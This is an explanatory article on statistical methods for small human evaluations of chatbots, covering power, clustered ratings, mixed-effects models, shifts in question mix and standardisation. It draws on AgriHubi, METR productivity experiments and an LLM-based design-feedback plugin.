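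In Lee's data, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 votes. For the median pair, 26 votes would have been enough to detect a difference, but among the six pairs with win rates between 40% and 60%, the median pair needed about 500. Lee concludes that human evaluations are often inconclusive because they collect too few judgments, not because the models are equally good. Successive versions of one assistant tend to share most of their parts, so they probably resemble the close pairs more than the median one.

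Some recent studies estimate beforehand how many participants they need. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated its human comparison before recruiting and found that 80 participants would recover the correct ranking of the systems with at least 90% probability. It then recruited 106, who made 3,180 judgments. It defined power as the chance of getting the ranking right, not the chance of finding a significant difference. A ranking can become stable while the scores are still uncertain. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of speech synthesis in Indian languages, the order of the systems stabilised at 100 to 200 raters, but the scores were still so uncertain that small gaps between neighbouring systems meant little.

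### Does it all rest on a guess?

A common objection to power calculations is that nobody knows the true difference before the study. A researcher who can collect only 50 ratings per round can assume a gain of 0.8, find that 50 ratings are enough, and proceed. Gelman and Carlin cite the term "sample size samba" for this habit of adjusting the assumed effect until it justifies the sample researchers already have.

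A pilot study of 50 votes can identify a very large difference but is nearly useless for planning a study to detect a small one. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and gives an example in which a new model wins 28 of 50 votes, or 56%, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 votes. But the Wilson interval for 28 out of 50 runs from 42% to 69%. If the true win rate were 69%, about 70 votes would be enough, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. Gelman and Carlin warn against such estimates because they are imprecise and because people tend to pursue the pilots that happened to look promising.

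The team could instead plan for the smallest difference that would matter to it, whatever the true difference may be. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of psychological studies that tested against such a minimum, found that many gave no proper justification for it and some chose it after collecting the data. Researchers seem able to learn this skill, however. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (2026), Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues found that most of 57 memory researchers managed to set a minimum when they had suitable materials. Gelman and Carlin worry that the smallest difference worth caring about may still be larger than any plausible one, in which case the study will be too small to detect the true effect. This is less of a problem for a chatbot team. If a gain below 0.3 would not change its decision, it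 doesn't matter if the study misses one.

The objection applies least to the minimum detectable difference, because calculating it requires only the number of ratings and their standard deviation, not a guess about the true gain. Before a first round, the standard deviation must be guessed too, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it can hardly exceed 2. AgriHubi's were 1.18 and 1.39. In April, with 67 ratings collected and about 50 more to come, the AgriHubi team could have calculated that it would probably miss any gain much smaller than 0.7. It could then have decided whether to collect more ratings, ask both versions the same questions, or treat the August round as a search for remaining faults.

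Calculating power from the observed gain instead of a guess adds no information. Taking AgriHubi's 0.31 as the true gain gives a power of 24%, but Card and colleagues point out that power calculated this way is only the p-value in another form. It is more informative to calculate power for several possible gains, as in the table above, and let readers judge which are realistic.

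## When fifty ratings count as fewer than fifty

The standard errors, intervals and power figures given so far for AgriHubi treat its ratings as independent, which means that knowing one rating doesn't help predict another. This would be roughly true if 47 strangers had each asked one question. In most small studies, though, a few people give several ratings each, and a user who gives one response a 2 is more likely than others to rate the next one low.

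### Why ratings come in clusters

Some users rarely give a 5 to anything, and experts notice errors that beginners miss. Users also tend to ask about their own concerns, so a potato farmer will repeatedly get poor answers from an assistant that is weak on potatoes.

Ratings can also resemble each other because they come from the same conversation, where a misunderstanding in the first response often spoils the follow-ups. The same can happen when responses draw on the same document. Hasan and colleagues report that scanning errors and uneven splitting of documents kept early versions of AgriHubi from using their sources properly, which would affect every answer that relied on a badly processed document. A busy hour on the server may also have lowered several ratings at once.

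Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as several ratings from one user, a cluster. A strict user who rates five responses pulls the mean down five times, whereas strict and generous ratings from five different users partly cancel out. The ordinary standard error assumes this cancelling, so it is too small when ratings are clustered.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

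The usual measure of how much ratings in the same cluster resemble one another is the intraclass correlation, also called the intracluster correlation and written ρ (rho). *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the sum of the variances between and within clusters. If the clusters are users, ρ is 0 when all users have the same average rating, and 1 when each user gives the same rating every time.

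The effect on the mean follows from the variance of a sum. For n independent ratings with variance σ², the variance of the sum is nσ². If each user gives m ratings, every rating also has m − 1 partners from the same user, and each partner adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the sum is then nσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The last factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of ratings by it gives the effective sample size:

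design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Suppose 10 users give 47 ratings, or 4.7 each on average, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3.7 × 0.3 = 2.11, so the 47 ratings carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. The true standard error is √2.11 = 1.45 times the ordinary one. An ordinary 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 82% of the time, and a significance test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between two equally good versions about 18% of the time.

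Killip and colleagues describe a trial of medical advice in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients. The researchers had calculated that 128 patients would give 80% power. But with a ρ of only 0.017 among patients of the same physician, the design effect was 1.53, so the 128 patients carried as much information as 84 independent ones. A journal rejected the paper for having 61% power. Recruiting 16 physicians with 10 patients each would have raised the power to 83%.

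Each user's ratings form a cluster, and enlarging the clusters helps less and less because more ratings from the same people reveal little about other people. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998) gives the variance of a cluster's mean as the variance between clusters plus 1/m of the variance within them, where m is the cluster size. Only the second part shrinks as m grows. With ρ = 0.3, ratings from ten users can never count as more than 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33 independent ratings, and 470 ratings from them would count as only 32.

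The formula applies when all users give the same number of ratings. When they don't, m becomes the sum of the squares of the users' rating counts, divided by n. If one user gives 20 of the 47 ratings and nine others give three each, the design effect rises to 3.8 and the effective sample size falls to 12. Averaging each user's ratings first and then averaging the ten means raises it to about 19, but the result then measures the satisfaction of the average user rather than the quality of the average response.

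A published table of ratings doesn't show ρ, and estimates from other fields vary widely. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (2004) estimated ρ for 1,039 variables in 31 medical studies and found a median of 0.010 and a range of 0 to 0.84. Most of these estimates describe different people who share a clinic. One person's repeated ratings are likely to be much more alike, so 0.3 is a plausible assumption.

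### AgriHubi under three assumptions

The number of AgriHubi's users is unknown, and the listed fields that its database stores with each rating include the time and the model but no user ID. The table shows how many independent ratings August's 47 ratings (mean 2.94) would count as if 20, 10 or 5 people had given them in equal shares and ρ were 0.3.

| Users in August | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the mean |
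|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (independent ratings) | 1.0 | 47 | 2.53 to 3.34 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 33 | 2.43 to 3.44 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 22 | 2.27 to 3.60 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 13 | 1.88 to 3.99 |

Having fewer users widens the confidence interval by more than the drop in effective sample size alone would, because it also makes the estimate of how much users differ less precise. The multiplier from the t distribution is therefore larger. It is 2.26 for ten users and 2.78 for five, compared with 2.01 for 47 independent ratings.

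With ten different users in each round, the standard error of the difference between April and August would be 0.38 instead of 0.25. The minimum detectable difference would rise from 0.70 to about 1.06, more than one point on a five-point scale.

### Clustered standard errors

A team that has recorded who gave each rating doesn't need to guess ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that estimates the resemblance from the data:

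clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, x̄ is the overall mean, and the sum runs over all pairs of different ratings in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two ratings from one user are both above or both below the mean, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive, which increases the clustered standard error. If ratings within a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, and the clustered standard error stays close to SE.

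If four users each give three ratings (5, 4, 5; 2, 1, 2; 3, 4, 3; and 2, 3, 2), the mean is 3, the ordinary standard error is 0.37 and the standard error clustered by user is 0.58.

Miller measured how much clustering matters in automated tests of Anthropic models, where the clusters are groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.1 times as large.

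These tests have hundreds of clusters, while a small user study may have five or ten. Bowyer and colleagues simulated right-or-wrong answers to clustered questions, from 10 questions in 2 clusters up to 300 questions in 60. In small samples, both the clustered and the ordinary intervals contained the true success rate less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulation was a hard test because its clusters had an average correlation of about 0.6. Like their simulation of independent questions, it also favoured the Bayesian method.

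The clustered formula fails with few clusters because it uses deviations from a mean that those same clusters determine. If one user gave all the ratings, the deviations would add up to zero, so the clustered standard error would be zero, even though a single user provides no information about how users differ.

For ratings on a five-point scale, a simple alternative is to calculate each user's mean and treat those means as the data. In the example, the four means are 4.67, 1.67, 3.33 and 2.33. Their standard error is 0.65, and with the t multiplier for four observations, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1, which is wider than the scale. The twelve ratings therefore give almost no information about how other users would rate the system.

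### New users and new questions

A user study samples both users and questions, and grouping ratings by user accounts only for the sampling of users. The team also wants to know how the system will do on questions that nobody asked during the test. If fifty people rate the response to one question, the team gets a good estimate of what people think of that response but learns hardly anything about how the system answers other questions.

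Psychologists have argued about this for decades, because their experiments often show many participants the same few words or pictures. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) criticised researchers for treating the words as a fixed effect, as if they were the only words of interest, when they should be treated as a random effect, a sample from a larger set. Researchers who treat their words as fixed can draw conclusions about other people, but only for those words. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that ignoring the sampling of either participants or items causes substantial bias.

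They recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the variance due to users and to questions together with the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two versions. In lme4, a package for the statistics language R, a basic model is rating ~ version + (1 | user) + (1 | question), where the terms in brackets give each user and each question an average of their own. If every user rates the response to every question, the standard error of a single version's mean is:

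standard error = √( user variance / users + question variance / questions + remaining variance / ratings )

The next table applies this to 50 ratings with a standard deviation of 1.2. It assumes that 30% of the variance comes from users, 20% from the questions and their responses, and 50% from everything else. Where users ask their own questions, the question variance is also divided by 50.

| Who rates what | Standard error of the mean |
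|---|---|
| 50 users, one question of their own each | 0.17 |
| 10 users, five questions of their own each | 0.25 |
| 10 users, the same five responses | 0.34 |
| 50 users, the same response | 0.56 |
| 1 user, 50 questions | 0.67 |

For the single user, the ordinary formula would give about 0.14, because the ratings can't vary with the user when there is only one.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that when the number of items is small and fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. It cites a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. It also shows that, for the same number of responses per person, giving each participant different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. If writing that many items is impractical,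 researchers can divide participants into groups and give each group its own items. With 15 items per person, 30 participants in three groups would cover 45 items instead of 15.

AgriHubi's users asked their own questions, which is better for estimating one version's score. A mixed-effects model of such data can separate differences between users from other variation in the ratings, but it can't do the same for questions because each question has only one rating. With five or ten users, its estimate of how much users differ is also very rough.

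Not every study needs both kinds of generalisation. An office that builds an assistant for its own ten employees and tests it with all ten has no other users to generalise to. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only the listed questions matter.

### When raters disagree and the model varies

Two people may rate the same response differently because one is stricter in general, which a mixed-effects model includes in user variance, or because they disagree about that particular response. For example, an adviser may value a list of sources that a farmer in a hurry finds useless. Averaging over more raters makes a response's score more precise but can hide this disagreement, because a response that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 has the same mean as one that everyone scores 3.

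*How Many Raters Do You Need?* criticises the usual evaluation methods in machine learning for assuming that each item has a single correct answer and that models behave predictably. It studies the trade-off between the number of items and the number of ratings per item for two hypothetical models, allowing for variation in both the models and the raters. It finds that comparing closely matched models takes more raters than is typical.

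Responses to the same question vary too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Wang calls this prediction noise, in contrast to data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In a user study, the spread of the ratings already includes prediction noise, so the standard error needs no correction for it. Prediction noise is more likely to mislead developers who ask a badly rated question again, get a good answer and conclude that their last change fixed the problem.

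Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, makes the answers more repeatable but does not necessarily make the score more precise. Miller gives the example of a model answering true-or-false questions, with its probability of being correct spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, and the variance between questions triples. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a programming test. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Changing the temperature also changes the system that users will get.

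### Where to spend the next rating

If a team can collect only a fixed number of ratings but can add questions freely, it should use each rating on a new question. If there are N ratings in total and K per question, each of a different answer, the variance of the mean is (K × variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question) / N, which grows with K. In another example of Miller's, answers are right or wrong and the difficulty of questions is spread evenly, so the variance between answers is twice the variance between questions. With 60 graded answers, the standard error is then 6.5 percentage points for 60 questions answered once, 7.5 for 30 questions answered twice and 9.1 for 15 questions answered four times.

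Miller nevertheless recommends sampling several answers per question, because automated tests have a fixed list of questions and grading another answer takes little extra work. In the same example, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Adding more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because it doesn't reduce the variance between questions.

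New users do cost something, because a team has to find and brief them. The number of ratings per user that gives the most precise mean for a given budget is:

ratings per user = √( (cost of a new user / cost of another rating) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

If recruiting a user takes 30 minutes of work, a rating takes 3 minutes and ρ is 0.3, the best number of ratings per user is 4.8. Asking ten users for about five ratings each is therefore a sensible use of a small budget, as long as the team counts the 50 ratings as about 22. With ρ = 0.1, the best number would be about nine. The same formula works for questions that take a lot of work to produce, for example because an agronomist has to write each one and check the facts. In that case, ρ measures how alike the ratings of one question are.

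Repeated ratings of one question are also useful when the team wants to know how much raters disagree, or when a rare bad answer would do harm. If one in ten answers about a pesticide dose is wrong, a team that checks only one answer will probably miss the problem.

Prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, matters relatively more when a team compares two versions on the same questions, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang compared pairs of models on automatically graded tests and found that prediction noise was typically larger than the remaining data noise. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its standard error was usually more than twice as large, so averaging several answers to each question made small differences much easier to detect.

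## How a different mix of questions changes the score

AgriHubi's users asked different questions in April and August. The standard errors calculated so far account for chance variation in which questions came up, but they assume that both rounds drew on the same pool of questions. Hasan and colleagues kept the topics similar but noted that the types of question differed. If the August users asked for simple facts more often and ten-year plans less often, the average score could have risen without any improvement in the answers.

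### The average as a weighted sum

A round's question mix is the share of each type of question in it. If s is a type's share of the ratings and m is the mean rating for that type, the mean for the whole round is the sum over all types:

mean = Σ s × m

The mean rating can rise because users rate some type of question more highly, or because more of the questions belong to a type that already gets high ratings. This holds for any way of sorting the questions into types, as long as each question belongs to exactly one type.

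A shift in the mix can even outweigh a change in quality that runs the other way. Suppose a team collects 60 ratings of one version of its assistant, makes some changes, and collects 60 ratings of the next:

| Type of question | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 20 ratings, mean 3.6 | 40 ratings, mean 3.4 |
| Long-term planning | 40 ratings, mean 2.1 | 20 ratings, mean 1.9 |
| All | 60 ratings, mean 2.6 | 60 ratings, mean 2.9 |

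Users rated the new version 0.2 lower than the old one on both types of question, but its average was 0.3 higher because it was tested on a smaller share of planning questions, which both versions handled badly. Planning questions made up two-thirds of the first round, when users rated the old version, and one-third of the second, when they rated the new one.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early data, the disease killed a larger share of known cases in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients died more often in both countries.

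A reversal can't happen if each question type has the same share in both rounds. It also can't happen if the worst-rated type in the second round scores above the best-rated type in the first, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of its parts. Two versions of one assistant rarely differ that much. Full reversals are uncommon, and simulations that the encyclopedia cites put their probability in randomly generated tables below 3%. A team is much more likely to meet a milder form of the problem, in which the change in mix exaggerates a real gain, hides one, or makes one appear where there is none.

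### Splitting the change in two

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, worked on the same problem with death rates, which depend on how old a population is as well as on how healthy it is. In 1955 she published a formula that splits the difference between two rates into a part from the composition of the groups and a part from the rates within them. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write it out for yes-or-no outcomes, and the same algebra works for mean ratings. With s₁ and m₁ from the first round and s₂ and m₂ from the second:

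change in the mean = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

The left-hand sum is the part of the change that comes from the mix. It multiplies each type's change in share by that type's average rating over the two rounds. The right-hand sum is the part that comes from ratings within types. It multiplies each type's change in rating by its average share over the two rounds. Multiplying out the brackets cancels the cross terms and leaves Σ s₂m₂ − Σ s₁m₁, so the two parts add up to the whole change.

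In the example, the share of simple facts rose by a third of all questions, and the share of planning questions fell by the same amount. Over the two rounds, simple facts had an average rating of 3.5 and planning questions 2.0, so the change in mix contributed 3.5/3 − 2.0/3 = +0.5 to the change in score. Ratings within each type fell by 0.2, which contributed −0.2. The two contributions add up to the observed change of +0.3.

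Kitagawa also gave a version with a third part for the interaction, the effect of shares and rates changing together. The two-part version splits that effect evenly between shares and rates by using averages of both rounds. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo later proved a similar formula, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, for the change over time in any population average, not only rates.

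The calculation needs only the number of ratings and the mean rating for each type in each round. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can use the method on published totals without individual data. They call the right-hand sum the residual because it contains everything the chosen types do not account for. In a user study, that includes better answers, but also more generous users and questions that became easier without changing type.

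Sampling error is larger for the part from the ratings than for the part from the mix. If ratings within each type have a standard deviation of 1.1, the part from the mix in the example is 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.07, and the part from the ratings is −0.20 with a standard error of about 0.21. Even a small study can show that the mix has shifted the average, because the shares of the questions asked are known exactly and the difference between the two types is large. It can hardly show whether the answers got better or worse. The data in the example would be good evidence against the apparent gain but only weak evidence that the new version is worse.

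### AgriHubi's 0.31

Hasan and colleagues did not publish ratings by type of question, so outsiders cannot tell how much of AgriHubi's gain came from a change in the mix. We can still calculate how much the mix would have had to change to produce all of it. Suppose that easy questions scored 1.5 points higher than hard ones in both rounds and that the answers did not improve. Each percentage-point increase in the share of easy questions would then raise the mean by 0.015. The whole gain of 0.31 would require an increase of about 21 percentage points, for example from 40% to 61%, which is about ten questions in a round of 47 ratings.

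A change in the mix could also have hidden a larger improvement. If the share of easy questions had instead fallen by 21 percentage points, the answers would have had to improve by about 0.62 points to produce the gain the team observed.

Chance alone would rarely shift the share of easy questions by 21 percentage points. If both rounds drew on the same pool and half of its questions were easy, the difference between the two rounds' shares would have a standard error of about 10 points, and a difference of 21 points or more in either direction would occur in about 3% of studies. A shift that large would usually have another cause, such as different people asking the questions.

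### Why more ratings don't help

Collecting more ratings shrinks chance differences in the mix of questions, but not differences caused by a change in what users ask. If 40% of users' questions are easy in April and 61% are easy in August, a thousand times as many ratings will only measure those shares more exactly. The two mean ratings will converge to values 0.31 apart, even though the answers are equally good in both months.

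When the mix of questions changes between rounds, a larger study is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose two versions are equally good, ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the change in the mix raises the second round's average rating by 0.31. The difference will be statistically significant in about 25% of studies with 50 ratings per round, 73% with 200 and 98% with 500, instead of the intended 5%.

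### How the mix shifts by itself

Teams seldom change the mix of questions deliberately, but it often changes because new people start testing. Colleagues who know which documents are in the system tend to ask about what those documents cover, while outside users ask about whatever they need to know. New testers also rate differently, as the next section explains.

Even when people ask for the same information, their wording affects the answers. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite questions from three standard tests in the styles of 1,200 invented people, who differed in traits such as age, education, native language and occupation. They kept only the rewritten questions that still included the information needed to answer them. The change in a single model's score varied by 15% to 80% depending on the style, and most styles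 led to lower scores than standard prompts. Because models imitated how people write, real testers' wording may differ less or in other ways.

The season can also affect the score. Finnish farmers prepare to sow in April and harvest in August, so they probably need different advice in those months, and some kinds of advice are easier to find in the documents than others.

The system itself also affects which questions users ask. When an assistant improves, people bring it harder problems, which lowers the average rating. When it fails at something, they stop asking for it. Hasan and colleagues report that unstable answers in Swedish reduced the trust of bilingual users. Suppose that, in a similar system, 10 of 50 questions are in Swedish and get a mean rating of 1.5, while the 40 in Finnish get 3.0. The overall mean is 2.7. If the people asking in Swedish stop using the system and everyone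 else carries on as before, the next round's mean will be 3.0. This will look like an improvement, but the mean will have risen only because those users left.

### Withheld tasks in METR's experiments

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that people's choice of tasks changed as the tools improved. Its experiments measured working time rather than ratings. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers chose 246 tasks from the to-do lists of their own software projects. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

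METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, the estimated time saving was now 18%, with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. For the 47 new developers, it was 4%, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% loss.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal, although the results look like rapid progress between two rounds. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part had become selective about their tasks, and 30% to 50% of them told METR (2026) in a survey that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that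 would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem.

The tasks missing from the data are the ones where AI was expected to help most, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. It also thinks the bias is limited, because it seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

Assigning tasks at random did not prevent this, because the developers withheld tasks before the assignment. Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it can't make the second experiment's tasks comparable to the first's or to the developers' ordinary work. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI, which made the two groups within the experiment less comparable too.

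METR still believes that AI tools probably speed developers up more in early 2026 than they did in early 2025, partly because of what participants told it. It considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

In METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone spent up to eight hours making the same script run faster, using one of two models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Giving everyone the same task removes differences in the mix of tasks, as asking both versions the same questions does in a user study, but results from one task are weak evidence about other work.

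### Lower ratings for the same tool

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) show the opposite shift, towards harder material, in *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*. They built a plugin for the design program Figma that sends a draft of an app screen to GPT-4 and returns suggestions for improving it. Twelve experienced designers each worked on three drafts. For each one, they rated the suggestions, edited the draft, ran the plugin again and rated the new suggestions.

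| Ratings of GPT-4's suggestions | Original drafts | After edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 52% | 39% |
| Partially accurate | 28% | 26% |
| Not accurate | 20% | 35% |
| Helpful or very helpful | 47% | 33% |
| Slightly or not at all helpful | 34% | 51% |

The plugin and the model stayed the same, except that later requests to GPT-4 could also include suggestions the designer had dismissed. In a separate study of 51 drafts, three raters had judged 52% of suggestions accurate and 49% helpful, nearly the same as for the original drafts here, so the starting level was not a fluke.

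Duan and colleagues suggest that the designers' edits had removed many of the real faults, so GPT-4 had fewer left to find and began to report faults that did not exist. The researchers had also deliberately selected drafts with faults, which made the first round easier than a random selection would have. Their explanation is plausible, but the data do not exclude others. The designers may have become stricter or tired, and the third round of ratings covered only one of each designer's three drafts, which also changed the mix.

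If the team had updated the plugin between rounds, it could easily have blamed the update for the fall in scores. Whether to correct for the change in drafts depends on what the team wants to know. If it wants to know whether an update made the plugin worse, it should compare drafts of similar difficulty. But the lower scores should stand if the question is whether designers should keep using the plugin on a draft they have already improved, because those are the drafts the plugin would receive. Duan and colleagues conclude that the plugin may not yet be suitable for repeated use by expert designers.

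A chatbot's plain average rating is a fair measure of how satisfied users were with the responses to whatever they asked, but it is misleading as a measure of how much the system has improved.

### Reporting by type

The simplest correction after a study has ended is to publish the number of ratings and the mean rating for each type of question in each round. The AgriHubi team could still do this, because its database stores every question with its rating. Two people could sort the 114 questions by type in an afternoon, preferably without seeing the ratings or the dates. Users' complaints in August suggest at least two types, highly technical questions and questions in Swedish.

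In a small study, however, some question types will have very few ratings. If three technical questions get a 2, a 3 and a 4, the mean is 3 and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5, which is wider than the scale. Estimates for types with more ratings are also imprecise. If a type has 15 ratings in one round and 30 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.1, the minimum detectable difference between rounds is about one point.

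Testing five question types separately carries a 23% risk of finding at least one significant difference when nothing has changed. A table by question type therefore shows a change in the mix more reliably than it shows which kinds of answer improved.

### Standardised scores

To standardise a score, the team recalculates it as if every round had the same mix of questions. It chooses one mix, called the standard. For each round, it multiplies the mean score for each question type by that type's share of the standard mix, then adds the results. The method comes from demography. According to the US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, researchers have traditionally used it to remove the effects of population composition, such as age and sex, from overall death rates.

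Suppose that two rounds of 50 ratings look like this:

| Type of question | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 15 ratings, mean 3.40 | 30 ratings, mean 3.50 |
| Planning | 25 ratings, mean 2.40 | 17 ratings, mean 2.53 |
| Technical | 10 ratings, mean 2.00 | 3 ratings, mean 1.67 |
| All | 50 ratings, mean 2.62 | 50 ratings, mean 3.06 |

The first round's mix is 30% simple facts, 50% planning and 20% technical. With that mix, the second round would have scored 0.3 × 3.50 + 0.5 × 2.53 + 0.2 × 1.67 = 2.65 instead of 3.06. The next table shows the result for three possible standards:

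| Mix applied to both rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averages) | 2.62 | 3.06 | +0.44 |
| Round 1's mix | 2.62 | 2.65 | +0.03 |
| Round 2's mix | 2.98 | 3.06 | +0.08 |
| One-third of each type | 2.60 | 2.57 | −0.03 |

Nearly all of the gain disappears whichever standard is used. The gains with round 1's mix and round 2's mix average about 0.06, which equals the part from the ratings in Kitagawa's formula. The choice of standard makes little difference here, but it can matter a great deal when some question types improve and others get worse. A sensible standard is the mix the team expects in normal use, chosen before seeing the results.

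Standardising makes the estimate less precise. The three technical ratings in round 2 represent 20% of the questions, so each counts almost seven times as much as a rating of a simple fact. If one of the three had been a 4 instead of a 1, the plain average would have risen by 0.06 and the standardised score by 0.20. With a standard deviation of 1.1 within each type, the 50 ratings in round 2 are only as informative as about 32 ratings with the standard mix. The standard error of the standardised gain is about 0.25, so the gain of 0.03 has a margin of error of about half a point in either direction. Standardising therefore removes the evidence for an improvement, but an improvement is still possible.

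Merging small types makes the result more stable but removes less of the bias. The team would raise the standardised gain from 0.03 to 0.11 just by counting technical questions as planning questions. If users had asked no technical questions in round 2, merging would be the only option, since there would be no technical mean to reweight. Standardising also can't correct for shifts within a type. For example, August's planning questions may be simpler than April's even if their share is the same.

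Truong and colleagues used a version of this method on much larger tests, with 500 to 5,675 examples each. Their check for missing information removed different questions for different invented people, so each person's set could be easier or harder than the original test. To correct for this, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well the models had answered them in their original wording, then reweighted the scores so that each group had the same share as in the original test. Their measure of difficulty did not depend on the rewritten questions whose scores they were correcting. A team with 50 ratings usually has to judge difficulty from the questions alone.

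### Types defined after seeing the data

Teams often sort questions only after the ratings are in, so the results can influence the sorting. A team can group 114 questions by length, topic, language, number of technical terms or the job of the person who asked. Some of these groupings will make the new version look better, others worse. Teams can reduce this risk by having several people sort the questions without seeing the ratings and by reporting every grouping they tried.

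In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's second experiment and estimated that AI gave a 6% speedup over all tasks. TFD then tested whether AI helped more on tasks where the developers had predicted a large time saving. A first measure of the predicted saving gave odd results, so TFD divided the tasks by whether the prediction was at least 60 minutes. The speedup was 12% for tasks at or above this threshold and 5% for the rest. TFD says the choice of threshold favoured a large difference, because the aim was to see how much selection could matter. The two figures are useful for that purpose, but they are poor evidence that the effect really differs this much.

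The types must also describe the question, not the response. If a team calls a question hard because its answer got a low rating, any real improvement will look partly like a shift towards easier questions. Sorting AgriHubi's ratings this way, with questions rated 1 or 2 counted as hard, would attribute 0.18 of the 0.31 gain to the change in mix, whatever had caused it. Answer length and the number of follow-up questions are also unsuitable for defining types, because the new version can change them.

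### How large a shift would overturn the result?

When a team has no record of the questions, or too few ratings of each type, it can still calculate how large a shift in the mix would be needed to explain the whole gain. This is a sensitivity analysis. For two types, the required shift is the gain divided by the difference between their mean ratings. For AgriHubi's gain of 0.31, this gives:

| Easy questions score higher by | Rise in the share of easy questions that would explain the gain |
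|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 62 percentage points |
| 1.0 points | 31 percentage points |
| 1.5 points | 21 percentage points |
| 2.0 points | 15 percentage points |

The published ratings limit how far apart the average ratings for easy and hard questions can have been. If half of April's questions were easy and received all of the highest ratings, the easy half would have averaged 3.6 and the hard half 1.6, a difference of 2.0. Question type never predicts ratings that perfectly, so even a difference of 1.5 is high. A difference of one point and a shift of 10 percentage points in the mix seem more likely. Together they would account for 0.1 points, or about a third of the gain.

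A team can also widen its confidence interval to allow for a shift in the question mix. If the share of easy questions could have changed by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, and average ratings for easy and hard questions differ by 1.5 points, the shift could have moved the gain by up to 0.15. AgriHubi's interval of −0.19 to +0.80 would then become −0.34 to +0.95. Sampling error is still a larger source of uncertainty than the question mix, but with ten times as many ratings the two would be about equal.

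TFD used a similar what-if calculation for the tasks missing from METR's data. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. The estimated speedup then rose from 6% to 20%. TFD presents the 20% as a rough idea of the possible effect, not a correction, because nobody knows how long the withheld tasks would have taken. A sensitivity analysis like this shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

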